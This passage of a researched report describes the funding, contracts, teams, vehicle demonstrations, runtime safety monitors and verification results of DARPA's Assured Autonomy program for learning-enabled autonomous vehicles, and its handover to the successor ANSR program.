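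XAI's figures for the same three years add up to $62.33 million, so the two programs were about the same size. DARPA asked for 46% more for Assured Autonomy in 2020 than it had provided in 2019, but the program's share of the wider project, by then renamed Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis, would still have fallen from 23% in 2018 to 16% in 2020. The project was growing faster than the program as DARPA started other AI programs.

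Some of the planned work slipped by a year between the two requests. In February 2018 DARPA expected to finish the challenge problems in fiscal 2018 and to apply the technology to several vehicles in 2019. In March 2019 it reported only "initial" challenge problems for 2018 and planned the work on several vehicles for 2020. DARPA gave almost the same reason for the 2019 and 2020 increases, that development was accelerating and teams would be testing on several platforms. The research teams started in spring 2018, only about five months before the fiscal year ended, so they weren't necessarily late.

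### Individual awards

The Air Force Research Laboratory awarded at least two of the contracts, one of $7,783,517 to Rockwell Collins (later part of Collins Aerospace) and one of $7,196,463 to Vanderbilt University, according to *Air Force Research Laboratory Examining Autonomous Cyber Systems*, a notice from the military communications and electronics association AFCEA. HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts, lists a third award of $9,961,662 to the research company HRL Laboratories in May 2018, with a potential value of up to $12,613,504.

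The three awards were originally worth $24.9 million in total. All three were for research and tools, so the total excludes the teams that supplied the vehicles. The competition drew 34 bids. Rockwell Collins and Vanderbilt were both due to finish by 26 April 2022, which fits the schedule Neema presented eight months before the awards.

The Rockwell Collins and HRL contracts reimburse each company's costs and add a fixed fee, while Vanderbilt's contract covers costs only. The fee doesn't vary with results, so a company wouldn't have lost any of it for missing a technical target. DARPA's main leverage was probably its choice of which work to keep funding.

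The award notices also show that the budget entries don't match payments exactly. The Air Force laboratory committed $729,530 of fiscal 2017 research funds to Rockwell Collins and Vanderbilt when it signed their contracts, although DARPA listed no money for Assured Autonomy that year.

The program's total cost is not established. The March 2019 figures run only to September 2020, 29 months into the 48-month plan. For later years, DARPA gave forecasts only for the AI project as a whole. If DARPA received its full request for 2020 and kept spending at that rate for the remaining 19 months, the total would be about $99 million. The real figure may well be lower, because DARPA often spends less on a program as it nears its end. In the same request, it cut Brandeis, a data-privacy program, from $18.87 million to $6.52 million as development work ended.

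## Who did the work, and how did the program run to its close?

Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center supplied the test vehicles. Neema's slide for a University of Maryland panel, published in ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), shows which teams worked on each of the four technical areas.

| Area | Work | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Design (TA1) | Formal verification | Collins Aerospace with Stanford; Vanderbilt; University of Pennsylvania; HRL Laboratories with Carnegie Mellon; Imperial College London |
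| | Simulation-based testing | University of California, Berkeley; Vanderbilt; Collins with the University of Minnesota |
| | Generating monitors | Collins with the Kestrel Institute; Vanderbilt; Galois; a performer listed as DOLL |
| Monitoring (TA2) | Detecting problems | Vanderbilt; Berkeley; Pennsylvania |
| | Recovering from them | Galois; DOLL; Collins |
| Assurance cases (TA3) | Building the cases | SGT; Vanderbilt; Collins; Pennsylvania |
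| Platforms (TA4) | Air | Boeing |
| | Underwater | Northrop Grumman |
| | Land | Ground Vehicle Systems Center with HRL |

Collins, Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania worked in all three research areas, as DARPA had encouraged bidders to do. Galois, a software company, worked in two. Its *Assured Learning* describes the company's project as a safety and verification framework for several kinds of autonomous vehicle.

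HRL's two entries are odd, because the 2017 rules barred platform teams from doing research in the other areas. DARPA may have relaxed the rule, or HRL may have only helped the Army fit its tools to the vehicle. Either way, the people who set the land vehicle's tests were less separate from the researchers whose work was tested than DARPA originally planned.

### From two platforms to three

Neema had expected two platforms. He told Inside Defense on 21 May, apparently in 2018, that the program would use testbeds from Boeing and Northrop Grumman, including a modified Cessna. The research teams had started work without knowing which platforms they would use. "We don't know which platforms DARPA will select," HRL Laboratories' lead researcher said in the company's *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018), adding that HRL's tools would suit any autonomous vehicle.

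DARPA had added the Army's vehicle to the other two by the end of the first phase, but it is unclear exactly when or why. The extra vehicle made for a better test only if teams tried the same method on several vehicles, but in the first-phase demonstrations that DARPA described, each team worked on just one.

### The first-phase demonstrations

The first phase lasted 18 months, as planned. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations that Neema picked out as showing "great progress".

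| | Air | Land | Underwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Boeing's small test aircraft, plus a simulator | Polaris MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle | Northrop Grumman's autonomous underwater vehicle |
| Research teams | Berkeley, Collins, SGT | HRL | Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania |
| Task | Taxi along the centerline and avoid obstacles | Follow a planned path around obstacles | Inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map |
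| Learned part | Neural network for taxiing | Software that sorts laser-scanner points into ground and not ground | Components for perception and control |
| Assurance method | Formal models, and monitors that trigger a safe response | Computer-checked proofs, and a monitor that measures departures from the mathematical model | Design tools that train, test and verify the learned parts |
| Reported result | Went around an obstacle; stopped when the camera was obscured | "Significant performance improvements" over a baseline | Time and energy "reduced significantly" |

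DARPA gave no figures for these results. It didn't report how many runs the teams made, how often the monitors missed a hazard or raised a false alarm, or how the teams did against the phase 1 targets. Neema also chose these three from "several examples of success", so they can't show how the program did on average.

The aircraft demonstration comes closest to what Neema had asked for. When something blocked the camera, the network's output was no longer trustworthy, and the safety software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. Collins also put a simulated defect into the taxiing network to see whether its monitors would step in, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes them as effective. This is a fair test of whether the switch to a safe alternative works, but it is weaker evidence about unforeseen faults, since Collins knew what was wrong with the network.

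HRL worked in the opposite direction. Its engineers used their tools to predict which situations could make an AI system behave unexpectedly, then ran those situations in a simulator to confirm that they led to unsafe behavior before moving to the real vehicle. If the predictions are accurate, engineers can use their few physical trials to test the dangerous cases.

The underwater vehicle needed only basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, and did in one mission what would normally take several. The faster inspection gives the Navy a reason to want a learned component, but it isn't evidence that the component is safe.

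The teams were running real vehicles by the end of phase 1, two phases earlier than in Neema's notional plan for a ship.

### How well did the monitors work?

Vanderbilt published more detail about its monitors in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, where Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues tested them on a simulated car with automatic emergency brakes, much like the example Neema used to launch the program. The car approaches an obstacle at 90 to 100 kilometers per hour from about 100 meters away. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning has to stop the car one to three meters from the obstacle.

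The researchers trained the distance network in light rain, at settings from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. To detect weather unlike that in training, the monitor uses a second network that compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. This network learned to reconstruct only images like those in the training data, so a large error suggests that the new image is unusual.

To determine whether the error is too large, the monitor compares it with the errors on ordinary images set aside for calibration. If only five of 1,000 calibration images have an error at least as large as the new image's, the new image scores 5/1,000, or 0.005. About one ordinary image in 200 would score that low by chance, so the monitor raises an alarm only when many low scores occur close together.

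Karsai and colleagues reported few false alarms and short delays in detecting the change. But the simulated rain altered only the images, not the car's braking. On a real road, heavy rain would both blur the camera's view and lengthen the stopping distance, leaving less time for the monitor to act.

The monitors took about as long to run as the networks they checked. If a network uses half of a vehicle's normal computing, a monitor that uses the same amount adds 50%, which just meets Neema's illustrative target for phase 1. To meet the 10% target for phase 3, the network could use no more than a tenth of the vehicle's normal computing.

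Neema's targets for monitors covered only computing power. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* sets out more useful measures of success, including low rates of missed problems and false alarms, though the university doesn't give the rates it achieved. It also includes a target for verifying large image networks at design time, for example in under 60 minutes.

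### A neural network flies a Cessna

After the first demonstrations, Neema wanted the methods to cover more hazards. The best-documented later demonstration took place in 2021 near Moses Lake, Washington, where a neural network planned how a Cessna Caravan should avoid another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) credits DARPA funding but doesn't name the program. The aircraft, the Boeing team and Collins's part in the monitoring all indicate that the demonstration belonged to Assured Autonomy. The demonstration may have been the program's planned capstone, but neither Boeing nor Collins called it that.

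Several design choices made the network easier to check. It received only eight numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and no camera images. Boeing trained it in a simplified simulator that limited turns to 3 degrees per second, below the real Cessna's limit of 5, so that the real plane could fly any route the network proposed. The network produced a list of waypoints for the next 400 seconds, which other software could examine before the autopilot followed them.

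*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) shows how Collins used that list. Collins's software predicted where both aircraft would go, checked whether the network's route and a backup route would each keep them far enough apart, and chose one of the two routes. Cofer's cases for a version that handles several hazards included a moving storm and a network with a deliberate defect.

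In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, Boeing's network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. The remaining failures, around 200, are far too many for an aircraft, and Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network needed a safety layer. In the failed cases the planes had started too close together, and in most of them a conflict was probably unavoidable. A backup route can't help much in such cases either, so the aircraft also has to detect the other plane sooner. The simulation also assumed that the network had the other plane's exact position and that the other pilot wouldn't react.

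The 98% is a simulation result. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a separate paper.

Formal verification found a more specific fault. Collins analyzed Boeing's network with Marabou, a tool that can prove a property for a range of inputs or find a case that breaks it. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart, the network always turned away, as it should. But Cofer reported that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This is a good result for the program's design, because engineers could set a monitor to detect that exact case. However, Collins published the analysis two years after the flight, and it is unclear whether anyone used it that way.

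In 2023 Cofer advised beginning with networks that are simple or whose failure would do little harm. He expected complex vision systems to remain a challenge where aviation demands the highest levels of assurance. His starting point leaves out much of what DARPA wanted to assure, including the camera-based brakes in Neema's first example.

### The toolbox

DARPA had promised publicly available tools for commercial and military users. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, an undated summary in the Pentagon's technical library, describes a toolbox released through an online research community for cyber-physical systems. It lists a second release, through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as "planned". It is unclear whether the second release took place.

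The charts also list a neural-network verification competition among the program's achievements. Such competitions run different tools on the same networks and properties, so their results can be compared. This was useful because DARPA had let each team propose its own measures, although the competition covered only one part of the program. Cofer was still recommending several of the competition's tools in 2023, including Marabou.

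The teams partly answered one objection to research like this, that a proof about a single network doesn't help a manufacturer much unless it connects to the requirements, design and tests for the whole vehicle. Vanderbilt's tools let engineers draw the vehicle's architecture in SysML, a modeling language that systems engineers already use. Engineers can then train the networks, build the monitors and assemble the assurance case in the same place, with a record of which data produced which result. Collins Aerospace says it likewise based its assurance case for the taxiing aircraft on a formal model of the system's architecture.

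Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, raised a different concern on the same panel as Neema. In the slides that ARLIS published, he pointed out that real-time safety monitors "bring own T&E [test and evaluation] demands". Every monitor is another piece of software that somebody has to check. Better design tools don't remove that work, though generating monitors automatically from proofs might reduce it.

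By June 2026, the program's website, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, was neglected. Its *Call for Papers* still advertised a 2024 conference, above long stretches of placeholder text in fake Latin. Developers may still maintain the tools elsewhere, but an engineer looking for them on the portal would have had little reason to trust it. The number of people who still use the tools is unknown.

### When did it end?

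Neema's original schedule had research finishing in April 2022, but it ran longer. DARPA still called Assured Autonomy "ongoing" on 1 June 2022, in the call for proposals for its next program.

Contract records suggest that some of the work went on for two more years. HigherGov lists a new end date of 30 August 2024 for Vanderbilt's contract and an increase in its value from $7.2 million to $9.9 million. HRL expected to finish by 1 May 2022, but its contract now has an end date of 30 September 2024. HigherGov marks that contract as complete, with $11.1 million committed out of a possible $12.6 million.

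An extension can simply allow time for final reports and invoices, but Vanderbilt's probably did more, since it added $2.7 million. The official closing date of Assured Autonomy is not established. These contract dates don't show when DARPA closed the program, because a contract can outlast the program that paid for it.

Neema was still the program manager in January 2021, but on 9 May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office named William Martin as project lead. Neema was still at DARPA, and less than a month later DARPA (2022) announced him as manager of the successor program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR).

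The goal seems to have survived the change. In October 2021 William Scherlis, who directed the office that ran the program, again described it as safety in "adversarial environments", the phrase that DARPA's 2018 budget request had softened. The 2018 wording was therefore probably an editor's choice and not a retreat from the goal. His slide in *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (Scherlis, 2021) also shows Northrop Grumman's Iver3 underwater vehicle and a neural network for processing sonar.

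### What DARPA thought was still missing

DARPA's call for the new program, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), is the closest thing to the agency's own assessment of Assured Autonomy. It credits the earlier program with verification tools that can "comprehensively explore" a system's behavior, monitors that detect when learned components behave differently than engineers expect, recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It also describes two problems that these had not solved.

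The first is repair. Verification and simulation had made it quicker to find faults in a neural network, but engineers could fix them only by retraining the network, which might not work. In ordinary software, an engineer can change the line that caused the mistake. If Boeing retrained its network to turn away from oncoming aircraft, it would have to repeat the whole analysis in case the network now did something wrong elsewhere.

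The second is that a vehicle whose monitor keeps switching to a backup may stay safe but never finish its job. Suppose a ship's monitor takes over in one encounter out of 20, and a patrol involves 30 encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance of completing the patrol without an interruption is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A better monitor would reduce false alarms, but only a better network would reduce the number of times the backup is really needed.

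DARPA blamed both problems on machine learning that relies on data alone. ANSR would combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules and facts. For example, a network might recognize the objects in a street, while a rule that engineers can read and check excludes an impossible interpretation. Assured Autonomy had mostly tried to assure existing learned components, whereas ANSR aimed to change the components to make them easier to assure.

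DARPA had a reason to stress what the old program couldn't do, because its call for proposals had to justify new spending. But Boeing's results fit both complaints. The network failed often enough to need a backup, and the verification tool could find the fault in the network but not fix it.

Some of the work carried over to ANSR. Collins joined an ANSR team, and SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* lists $5.4 million in funding for SRI, a research institute that does not appear on Neema's 2021 map of Assured Autonomy. Neema had handed ANSR on too, to Alvaro Velasquez, by the time DARPA had chosen its teams, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*.
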